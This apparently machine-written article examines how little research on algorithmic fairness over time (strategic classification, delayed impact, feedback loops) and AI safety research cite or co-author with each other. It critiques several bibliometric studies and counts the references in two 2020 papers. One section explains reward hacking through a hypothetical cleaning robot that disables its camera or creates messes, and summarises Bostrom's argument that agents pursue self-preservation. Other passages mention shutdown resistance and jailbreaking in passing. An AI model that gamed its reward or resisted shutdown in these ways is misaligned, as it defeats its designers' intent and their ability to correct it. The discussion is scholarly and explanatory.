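# Citation gaps between research on algorithmic fairness over time and AI safety research

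## The two research communities and the problems they share

A machine learning system finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, which can change the people and places that its next data will come from. Two research communities study this problem. One works on algorithmic fairness over time and grew mostly between 2016 and 2018 around algorithms for deciding on loans, jobs and police patrols. Its members ask how such decisions change the people they affect, and whether some groups end up worse off. The other works on AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through unintended goals, loss of control or misuse. A *citation gap* exists when two literatures cite each other less than their shared problems would suggest.

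The first community has no agreed name. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys much of this research and finds that researchers often use "temporal", "sequential", "non-static" and "dynamic" fairness interchangeably, though the settings they describe differ. *Fairness dynamics* is a convenient term for all research on how algorithmic decisions and the people they affect change each other over time. It includes long-term fairness, feedback loops and strategic classification, which means classifying people who can change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision.

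### A loan and what follows from it

Lending illustrates all of this. A bank trains a model on records of past borrowers to predict which applicants will repay, and lends to those who score above a cut-off. Machine learning normally relies on next year's applicants resembling last year's, but they may differ, and the model can be part of the cause.

Once loan applicants learn what raises a credit score, some will change only those features, for instance by paying down a credit card for the week of the application. They look safer but are as likely to default as before. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) modeled this as a game between someone who publishes a classifier and someone who responds to it. They noted that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping classifiers secret, especially in credit scoring. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021)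 also uses lending as an example, with the loan application as the features and whether the applicant repaid the loan as the label. But an applicant who finds steadier work in order to qualify has become a better risk, and a bank that guards against all change will punish that person too.

The loan itself then changes the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, gave this a simple form. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so for someone who repays with probability ρ the expected change in score is

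Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for default. Suppose that repaying adds 50 points and defaulting costs 100. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying can then expect to lose 10 points (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100), and a loan does good on average only where the chance of repayment is above two in three. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If it earns 1 on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one, it will not lend below 80%.

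A regulator might then require the bank to lend more to a disadvantaged group. Loans to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying cost the bank money but help the borrowers. Below 67%, each further loan lowers the group's average score, though this can't be seen when the loan is made. Liu and colleagues worked out when common fairness rules would cause this delayed effect.

A year later the bank retrains its model. It has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so the new data cannot correct a mistaken rejection. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) groups lending with hiring, college admissions and the prediction of reoffending because in each case the decision determines which outcomes the algorithm can learn from. The scores of accepted applicants have also changed, some through repayment or default and some through manoeuvring.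 The second model therefore learns from a population that the first one helped to make. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Performative prediction, a framework from 2020, is a general theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict.

### Where fairness dynamics came from

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a real predictive-policing algorithm on the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. It would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, where police had already been recording most of the drug crime. Lum explained the feedback loop in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Officers find crime where they go, those crimes enter the database, and the algorithm sends officers back to the same places. Ensign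 and colleagues then built a mathematical model to explain why the loop escalates.

Strategic classification came out of theoretical computer science, as a preprint in 2015 and a published paper in 2016. Delayed impact followed in 2018, as a criticism of fairness research that looked at a population at only one moment. The researchers did not all see their work as one subject, and Liu and colleagues called the policing model "rather different" from their own, both conceptually and technically. Moritz Hardt helped connect the strands by co-writing *Strategic Classification*, *Delayed Impact* and the 2020 paper on performative prediction, as well as a 2018 paper with Smitha Milli, John Miller and Anca Dragan, *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* brought strategy and fairness together by pointing out that one group may find a classifier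 easier to game than another does.

AI ethics is a wider field, concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the present harms of AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its roots to critical theory, science and technology studies, and applied ethics. Some research on fairness dynamics clearly belongs to this field. For example, the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes runaway feedback loops in automated hiring and draws on Lum and Isaac to describe them in policing.

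Other parts of this literature fit the fairness label badly because they deal mostly with equilibria and error bounds. Hardt and colleagues proved which cost functions allow efficient learning and which make a good classifier NP-hard to find, meaning that no known algorithm can find one efficiently. Their abstract doesn't mention fairness. A decade later, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) still starts from the same game between a decision maker and the people who respond.

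Any figure for the distance between AI safety and AI ethics as a whole is only indirect evidence about fairness dynamics. The works in Gohar and colleagues' bibliography appeared at the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS, the fairness, accountability and transparency conference FAccT, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, and the World Wide Web Conference. Roytburg and Miller, who measured the separation between AI ethics and AI safety, took their papers from twelve conferences in machine learning, language processing, and ethics and safety, for the years 2020 to 2025. That set excludes the economics conference and the founding papers of fairness dynamics, which were published before 2020. They also selected papers by keyword first, which could have excluded papers about cost functions. Their figure could therefore mislead in either direction when applied to fairness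 dynamics. For example, a theorist who publishes at ICML may well be closer to safety researchers than the average author in AI ethics is.

### An agent that games its reward

The standard example in AI safety is a hypothetical office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If designers reward the robot whenever it sees no mess, it can earn the reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque. If they reward it for each mess it cleans, it can earn more by making new messes. These are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measured objective without achieving what the objective was meant to capture. A related failure can occur even when the robot does not exploit its reward in this way. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its way, because the reward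 function gives the vase no value.

Amodei and colleagues called such failures accidents because nobody intends them. The designer wrote down something different from what they had in mind. Alignment is the effort to close that gap by making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and stresses that it concerns a system's objectives more than its capabilities. Alignment is only part of AI safety, because a perfectly obedient system can still do great damage if its user wants it to.

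The worry began in philosophy and concerned much more powerful machines. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave two general arguments for why this could happen. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with quite different final goals will have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, because an agent that no longer exists can seldom bring its goal about. Bostrom credited the underlying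 idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro.

*Concrete Problems* shifted the subject to systems that people could experiment on. Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed productively without bringing in superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. One of their examples is very similar to the bank example. An advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks, so a brief burst of popularity turns into permanent dominance. The designers wanted clicks to measure which advertisements were useful, but the system's own display choices distorted the measure.

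The bank and the cleaning robot both rely on a measure that stands in for something else. The bank uses a credit score for the ability to repay, and the robot uses a camera image showing no mess for a clean office. In both cases, acting on the measure makes it less reliable. Within a year of each other, Hardt and colleagues and Amodei and colleagues both appealed to Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

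The problems also differ in who games whom, since applicants game the bank's model and the robot games its own designers. Fairness researchers also want to know which group bears the loss, but the paperclip story has no groups. How much citation one should expect between the two fields depends on how much weight these differences deserve.

Amodei and colleagues knew that fairness research existed. Near the end of their safety agenda, they listed fairness among several neighbouring topics, including privacy and security. They gave it six references and a one-line question about how to keep machine learning systems from discriminating. They added that "fruitful intersection is likely to exist" between these topics and their own.

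### What citations and co-authorship measure

Bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, usually treats a citation as a sign of influence. As Bornmann and Leibel (2025) explain in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, this assumes that knowledge has flowed from the cited paper to the citing one. That assumption is often wrong. In the research they reviewed, up to half of citations were perfunctory, meaning that the cited work contributed nothing substantial, and up to 40% were there to persuade.

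In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 references cited in their papers. Respondents rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices, from 1 if the paper would have been much the same without it to 5 if it had motivated the entire project. They gave 54% of the references a 1 or 2.

The survey, which covered papers published in 2015 across many sciences, also found that references authors discovered early in a project influenced them more. At that stage authors relied more on colleagues, talks and classes, and later they turned increasingly to database searches. Two groups that attend different conferences might therefore lose the influential citations first and keep those added during drafting. This is an inference, and the pattern may differ in AI research.

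The main alternative to citation data is a co-authorship network, which links researchers who have written a paper together. Such a link is good evidence that they worked on a common problem. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they considered citations noisy and hard to interpret, citing in support Tahamtan and Bornmann's *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on why authors cite. But a co-authorship network doesn't record what researchers read, so a safety researcher who learns strategic classification from published papers and applies it alone creates no link to anyone. Roytburg and Miller accept this, and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation that leaves room for intellectual exchange. They also count the direction of citations as a difficulty, but direction is useful for the present question because one field may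 read the other without being read in return.

A reference list records what authors chose to acknowledge, so a missing citation is harder to interpret than one that is present. The authors may never have heard of the work, may have judged it irrelevant, or may have taken the same idea from an older source, as both communities did with Goodhart's law. A count of references can show that a connection is missing, but not why. Bornmann and Leibel consider a citation accurate if it points to work that the author actually used. By that standard, a safety researcher who has never come across strategic classification makes no error in leaving it out.

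Evidence could settle whether the two groups cite each other less than their shared problems would suggest. To find out, one has to pick papers on a problem that both fields study, check that the earlier paper was public in time for the later authors to find it, and compare the citation rate between the fields with the rate within each. A low count between papers on unrelated topics would not indicate a gap.

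A second question is whether the citation gap, if there is one, has done any harm. It would have done harm if, for example, two groups had to prove the same result separately, or one community ran into a failure years after the other had published a remedy. If the two communities' problems share little beyond vocabulary, reading separate literatures is ordinary specialisation, and we should expect few citations between them.

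## How separate AI ethics and AI safety are, by co-authorship and by text

Three large studies compare AI safety with AI ethics as a whole, one by co-authorship and two by what the papers are about. All three find that the fields are largely separate. But the co-authorship evidence is weaker than its headline figures make it look, and none of the studies examines fairness dynamics separately.

### Building the co-authorship network

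Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers in the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of the twelve conferences they studied, including workshop papers, demos and tutorials. They left out preprints, partly because preprints have not passed peer review and partly because many later appear as conference papers.

They then kept only the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they had drawn from surveys of each field. This left 11,831 papers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged from the title and abstract whether each paper's main topic was AI ethics or AI safety, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

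The keyword filter was crude. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, it caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model did much better, agreeing with two human annotators on 109 and 113 of 120 sampled decisions. But it received only papers that had already matched a keyword, so it could remove irrelevant papers but not recover relevant ones the keywords had missed. The 80% may be too high, because the ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

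Each paper's label also depended on keywords. Its score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by all the keywords it matched:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches).

The study called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0, and "mixed" if it scored anything in between. By this rule, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed. The study's preprint lists the keywords, and some are very general. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" count towards safety, while "transparency" counts towards ethics. An ethics paper whose abstract mentions the validation of a questionnaire could therefore count as mixed.

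Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the set because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 remaining authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 were mixed, so 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. This is evidence against two closed communities, although some of the mixing may come from the general keywords.

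### How often researchers work within their own field

Homophily here is the share of co-authorship links that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety researchers alone, and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because each cross-field link counts against both fields but only once in the total. The paper does not comment on this. For example, in a network with 277 links within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between the two, safety researchers have 377 links, of which 73.5% stay within safety. Ethics researchers have 314, of which 68.2% stay within ethics. The whole network has 591 links, of which 83.1% are within a field.

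The published figures fit this arithmetic to within rounding, so they include no third category for links to mixed authors, who make up half of the network. Roytburg and Miller cannot simply have left mixed authors out, because homophily among the remaining authors would then be 100%. Under their definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so two such people can never have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have counted at least some mixed authors as belonging to one side, but they give no rule for this in their methods section. Their claim that four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is therefore wrong.

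Even so, 83.1% is high. Network researchers judge such a number against a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what a measure would be by chance. Roytburg and Miller used two. In the first they kept every link in place and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the second they kept each author's number of links but randomised who was linked to whom. They report that homophily was significantly above chance in both cases, but they don't give the chance values. With the proportions in the example above, random pairing would put about half of all links within a field.

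However, part of the excess over chance comes from the method itself. A paper's keywords count towards the label of each co-author. If two co-authors each have only two papers in the set, their shared paper may supply half of the evidence for each label, so they will tend to get the same label whatever else they work on. Shuffling the labels removes both this overlap and any real preference for working within one's own field, so the test cannot separate the two effects. A fairer test would label each author from papers other than the shared one.

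Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Its overall homophily was lower, at 71.2%, and for safety papers it was only 46.5%, so more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of authors who publish with safety researchers on one paper and with ethics researchers on another.

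### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of people in the network with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these chains. The top 5%, about 228 people, lay on 88.1%.

They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on "a few central individuals", but their null models give a different impression. The table shows the share of connecting chains that ran through the top authors before and after removing the best-connected people from the network.

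| Authors removed | Chains through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| None | top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | top 1% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 100 | top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The column for shuffled labels gives the result for two groups picked at random from the same network, regardless of any connection to safety or ethics. The top 1% lie on 52.9% of the chains between these random groups. With the real division, the share is about five percentage points higher for the top 1% and less than two points higher for the top 5%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Most of the concentration exists because the network has a few very well-connected people who would link almost any two groups within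 it.

Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models after the top authors are removed. But removing 50 authors cuts the top 1% share from 58.0% to 13.2% in the real network and from 52.9% to 14.1% with shuffled labels, and the difference between 13.2% and 14.1% is not significant. After 100 authors are removed, the share is zero in all three networks. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so the share may be zero simply because they have all been removed. The measure also records which route the chains take, not how many researchers lose contact altogether.

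Roytburg and Miller's abstract, as published in July 2026, mistakenly attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers. The corresponding result in the paper is for 5% of authors.

A much smaller network suggests that collaboration within AI safety also normally depends on a few connectors. A group of doctoral students in the social sciences mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 that they had hand-picked as the field's canon. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the most important connectors. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Two hundred papers is a narrow base, and because the students did not include AI ethics, their network does not measure the distance between the fields.

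### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links between researchers. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This is better evidence of separation than the figures for top authors, because the real network differs clearly from the shuffled one.

The preprint also gives the figures for pairs within each field:

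| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At both five and seven co-authorship steps, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair is one percentage point and no longer significant. Cross-field pairs are the least connected only at three steps. These figures fit a close-knit safety community and a loosely connected ethics community better than they fit two close-knit communities with few links between them.

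The co-authorship results suggest that researchers in both fields mostly collaborate within their own field. The margin is probably real, but the labelling method inflates it. At greater distances in the co-authorship network, the fields are only slightly separated.

### What the two fields write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the risks studied and remedies proposed in AI ethics and AI safety research. The first version, from March 2026, covers 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and a later version has five more ethics papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of two conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). No peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so for safety they extended an existing collection of papers with work from 35 laboratories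 and individual researchers, including preprints.

They first listed specific risks for each field, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and refined the lists over three rounds. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper in random order and assigned it up to three risks. This author did this under two schemes, once using only the risks from the paper's own field and once using both lists. The second scheme could show overlap, because an ethics paper could receive a risk from the safety list. Only one person assigned the risks, so there is no way to know how often a second person would have made the same choices.

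The two fields have very different main concerns. Bias in automated decision-making was by far the most common ethics risk, with 843 papers. The most common safety risk was suboptimal modelling choices, with 282 papers, compared with 97 on reward hacking and 34 on resistance to shutdown. Much of this safety collection is therefore ordinary work on making machine learning reliable, so it may be closer to mainstream machine learning than a collection about catastrophic risk would be.

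Some risks came up almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers contained much discussion of people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, algorithmic management at work, data collection without consent, or the difference between actual and perceived fairness. Safety papers contained nearly all the discussion of tampering with an agent's reward signal, collusion between AI agents, self-improving systems, and mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system develops an objective of its own.

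Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven areas of overlap:

- lack of interpretability and explanation
- badly specified system requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- lack of transparency about data
- data distribution shift, meaning that a system meets data unlike the data it learned from
- malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers sometimes asked different questions about the same topic. Ethics researchers often wanted explanations that would help a person understand or contest a decision after something had gone wrong, while safety researchers more often studied a model's inner workings to monitor it and prevent failures. On distribution shift, safety researchers mostly studied how performance got worse, and ethics researchers asked whether a fair model would stay fair.

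The two fields differed more in their remedies than in the risks they addressed. Involving affected people in a system's design was common in ethics papers but almost absent from safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on monitoring language models' written reasoning in the safety papers but not in the ethics collection. They called the fields' shared work on learning human values and preferences perhaps the most striking overlap.

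Part of the contrast arises because they selected ethics papers by conference and safety papers largely by laboratory and researcher. The ethics set therefore omits technical fairness papers at ICML, which might resemble safety papers more closely than the average FAccT paper does. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for common ground. These choices probably make the fields look further apart than they are.

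The later version used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined that field's ideas with its own. Based on these scores, 95.4% of the papers fell under "disengagement", one of its four modes of engagement. But the engagement scale rewards papers for discussing the other field or its positions, so a safety paper could apply a result from fairness research and still score low if it did not discuss AI ethics.

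In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety neglects racism against Black people. They tested this with a language-model-assisted analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers, overtaking ethics papers. While 78% of ethics papers mentioned direct harms to society, only 11% of safety papers did. Race came up in just eight of the 2,182 safety papers and was central to none of them.

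The literature on race showed the same division. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described racial harm in terms of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the set. The central question in fairness dynamics is often which group loses from a decision. If safety researchers hardly ever ask about racial groups, they have little reason to look up research on delayed harm to those groups. However, Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main class, so they had to count a paper about both safety and ethics as one or the other.

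### Are the texts becoming more alike?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured similarity without assigning topics. They used SentenceBERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two papers is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

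The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The yearly average over all pairs of one ethics paper and one safety paper rose over time.

To find out which field was moving, they compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of the whole ethics collection, and each year's ethics papers with the average for safety. Safety papers had moved towards ethics more than ethics papers had towards safety. That fits some of the topics they found, since safety researchers now also write about governance and audits. Ethics papers had moved towards safety to some extent too, with recent ones on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training.

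They warn that part of the recent rise may have nothing to do with ideas. Many researchers now write with AI tools, which may be making scientific prose more uniform. Both fields also now study large language models and need the same words to describe them, which could have a similar effect. Either effect could occur without anyone in one field reading a paper from the other.

### Where fairness dynamics falls in these studies

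The keyword lists in the preprint of Roytburg and Miller's study do not include "strategic classification", "performative prediction" or "feedback loop". Each list has only about 80 terms, while the paper gives totals of 114 and 102, so some terms may be missing. The closest printed terms are "predictive policing", "disparate impact" and several phrases containing "fairness" on the ethics list, and "Goodhart's law", "distributional shift" and "strategic manipulation" on the safety list.

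This could misclassify research on fairness dynamics as safety research. An abstract about loan applicants' strategic manipulation of a classifier and the resulting distributional shift would match two safety keywords and no ethics keyword, so it would score 1. If the paper then passes the language model's check, it counts as pure safety, and its authors move towards the safety side of the network. If the abstract also mentions disparate impact, the score falls to two thirds and the paper counts as mixed. A co-authorship link between such a theorist and an alignment researcher might then count as a link within safety, even though it connects fairness dynamics with safety.

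The keyword filter would have excluded other papers before they reached the language model. About 95% of the papers at FAccT and AIES matched at least one keyword, but fewer than 6% of those at ICML did. A low rate is expected at ICML because most of its papers have nothing to do with ethics or safety. Still, a theoretical paper on how people respond to a classifier had to contain a keyword to pass the filter, while almost any paper at an ethics conference passed.

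A more basic problem with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study is that its ethics collection has no papers from ICML, NeurIPS or the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, venues that all appear in the bibliography of Gohar and colleagues' survey of long-term fairness. The collection does include work on fairness dynamics published at FAccT or AIES, but the study's categories hide much of it. None of the risks or remedies they list is specifically about strategic classification, performative prediction or feedback loops. They cite *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), a FAccT paper by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot on training models with synthetic data, as an example of "biased data generation". The closest category on their ethics list, loss of fairness under distribution shift, has about 30 papers and does not distinguish shifts caused by the model from shifts with outside causes.

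Silva and Oduro covered more of the relevant conferences, including ICML, NeurIPS and a small one on equity and access in algorithms and mechanism design, but not the economics conference. Their categories would also split research on fairness over time. A paper on delayed harm to a disadvantaged group fits their definition of AI ethics, but a paper on the equilibrium between a classifier and the people it classifies could easily be counted as general machine learning, which would exclude it from the comparison between ethics and safety.

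## Who cites whom: a count of reference lists

Reference lists are better evidence of who reads whom than co-authorship or similar wording, but none of the three large studies of AI safety and AI ethics counted them.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations partly because they considered citations noisy. They also argued that co-authorship shows full engagement with a colleague's research agenda, and that AI papers have enough authors to produce a dense network. Silva and Oduro classified papers by title and abstract, which contain no references. They present their study as a companion to Roytburg and Miller's, which had shown who is separated from whom. Silva and Oduro wanted to know what harms and evidence each side considers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also worked mainly from titles and abstracts, but the later version of their paper includes something close to a citation measure.

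### The nearest published figures

For that version, a language model read the full text of nearly every paper and recorded whether the paper referred to the other field at all. By this measure, 40% of the safety papers referred to AI ethics, while 25% of the ethics papers referred to AI safety. Timing may explain part of the difference. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers and only 34 safety papers accepted at eight leading conferences in 2020, so ethics researchers at that time had much less safety research to refer to.

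About 85% of the papers that referred to the other field counted as disengaged, meaning they mentioned it only in passing. Of the ethics papers that referred to safety, 5.5% rejected its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics.

These percentages count papers, not references, so a paper with one passing mention counts the same as a paper with twenty citations. A paper may also count if it names the other field without citing anything from it. The human checks that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe covered their engagement and integration scores, but not this yes-or-no label. The main problem here is that a reference to AI ethics need not be a reference to fairness dynamics. A safety paper that cites a study of racial bias in face recognition has referred to AI ethics, but its authors may never have heard of strategic classification.

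In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) analysed citations starting from the fairness side. They took the papers published at FAccT from 2018 to 2021 and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, one of them. An algorithm then divided this network into groups of papers that cited each other unusually often. None of the ten largest groups was about AI safety. They included groups on explainability, privacy and security, recommender systems, bias in computer vision, and strategic responses to algorithms, where the most cited paper was by Hardt and colleagues.

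The network included papers that cite FAccT research, so a large body of safety papers citing that research could have formed its own group. But safety papers may be scattered among the other groups, or may form a group too small for the top ten. The data also stop in 2021, when the main conferences had little safety research. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, so the same analysis might give different results now.

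Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 people connected with FAccT, asking what further values its research should address. At least one respondent suggested safety. Only 60 people replied, and 36 of them answered this question, so the responses are too few to show how common that view was in the community.

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database, to measure citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards. They found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science.

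Nobody seems to have published a count of how often research on algorithmic fairness over time and AI safety research cite each other. Three searches of a preprint server and one of the web found none. The searches used the names of broad fields, not terms such as "strategic classification", so they could have missed a study with a narrow title.

### Two reference lists from 2020

Without a published count, one can still check individual reference lists by hand. Two papers from 2020 are a good place to start because they come from different communities and are about almost the same phenomenon.

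*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the theory of that name. It first appeared in 2020 and was revised in March 2021. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system will exploit its ability to change its own input data. Both papers discuss recommender systems that alter what their users want.

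The count follows these rules:

- It includes a paper only if every entry in its reference list has been checked. That leaves these two papers and no surveys.
- A cited work belongs to AI safety if it is about preventing serious harm from AI through unintended goals, loss of control or misuse.
- A cited work belongs to fairness dynamics if it is about strategic classification, delayed effects on groups, performative prediction, or feedback between a decision algorithm and the people it judges.
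- The subject of the cited work decides, whoever wrote it. General research on machine learning belongs to neither literature.

Perdomo and colleagues list 42 references, and none is AI safety research. They group 17 under strategic classification, the dynamics of fair classification or predictive policing, though one of these is about services for homeless people. Another ten are mathematical works, and seven are about concept drift, the general problem of learning from data that change over time. The rest include two works on performativity from the social sciences, where the idea came from.

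Krueger and colleagues list 64 references, 15 of them about AI safety. They cite no research on strategic classification, delayed impact, performative prediction or feedback loops in policing.

#### Borderline authors and works

Counting by author would give a different result. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan helped write *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, which Perdomo and colleagues cite. Perdomo and colleagues also cite another strategic classification paper that Milli co-wrote. Milli and Dragan also helped write *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which Krueger and colleagues cite. It is an alignment paper about inferring what a designer wants from an imperfect reward function. If any work by an author active in both fields counted as a link, Perdomo and colleagues would have two links and Krueger and colleagues one.

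However, none of these citations brings an idea from one field into the other. Perdomo and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan for their work on strategic classification. Krueger and colleagues cite *Inverse Reward Design* to support a technical term for an environment without a reward function. Milli and Dragan were a possible link between the literatures, but the reference lists show no sign that either group used it.

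Some cited works are harder to classify. Krueger and colleagues cite Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), a book about racism in search engines, in a list of social harms that people attribute to filter bubbles and fake news. The book belongs to AI ethics, but it is not research on fairness dynamics as defined here. If the Krueger paper had been in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, that one citation might have been enough to count it among the 40% of safety papers that refer to ethics.

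*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018), by Virag Shah and colleagues, is harder to classify. Krueger and colleagues cite it for a feedback effect in which a system does well by pleasing some users and losing others, until the remaining users are mostly alike. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, describes nearly the same process in speech recognition. People with foreign accents stop using a product that recognizes their speech poorly, so its later training data come mostly from native speakers. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling feedback loop and treat it as a fairness problem.

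The count leaves out the paper by Shah and colleagues because its algorithm chooses options to offer people rather than judging the people themselves. Pagan and colleagues include recommender systems in their classification, so someone who followed them could reasonably count that paper, and perhaps also some of the filter-bubble studies that Krueger and colleagues cite. The count of zero for fairness dynamics as a whole therefore depends partly on the definition, but the definition doesn't affect the finding that strategic classification, delayed impact and performative prediction are absent.

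A broad definition of safety would also change Perdomo and colleagues' score. Researchers often treat robustness to changing data and to attack as safety problems, so the seven references on concept drift and two on adversarial classification could all count. But Perdomo and colleagues cite them as learning theory and as early work on strategic behaviour, and none of the nine is about an AI system with unintended goals.

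| Paper | References | To its own literature | To the other literature | Closest case | Why the authors cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | 42 | 17 | 0 | *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, with two authors who also worked on alignment | Fairness concerns in strategic classification |
| Krueger and colleagues | 64 | 15 | 0 | Shah and colleagues' paper on bandit learning | A system that gains by keeping some users and losing others |

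#### Where the authors looked instead

The two lists contain 106 references in total and share none. They don't overlap even in the general literature on changing data, where Perdomo and colleagues cite seven works on concept drift and Krueger and colleagues cite two on dataset shift, which is much the same subject. So the separation between these papers is wider than a division between fairness and safety.

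Krueger and colleagues paid attention to the effects of algorithms on society. About a third of their references, 21 of 64, are about fake news, filter bubbles and the harms of social media, which is more than they cite on AI safety. These 21 include psychology experiments, articles from *Wired* and the BBC, and web pages from Wikipedia and the Merriam-Webster dictionary.

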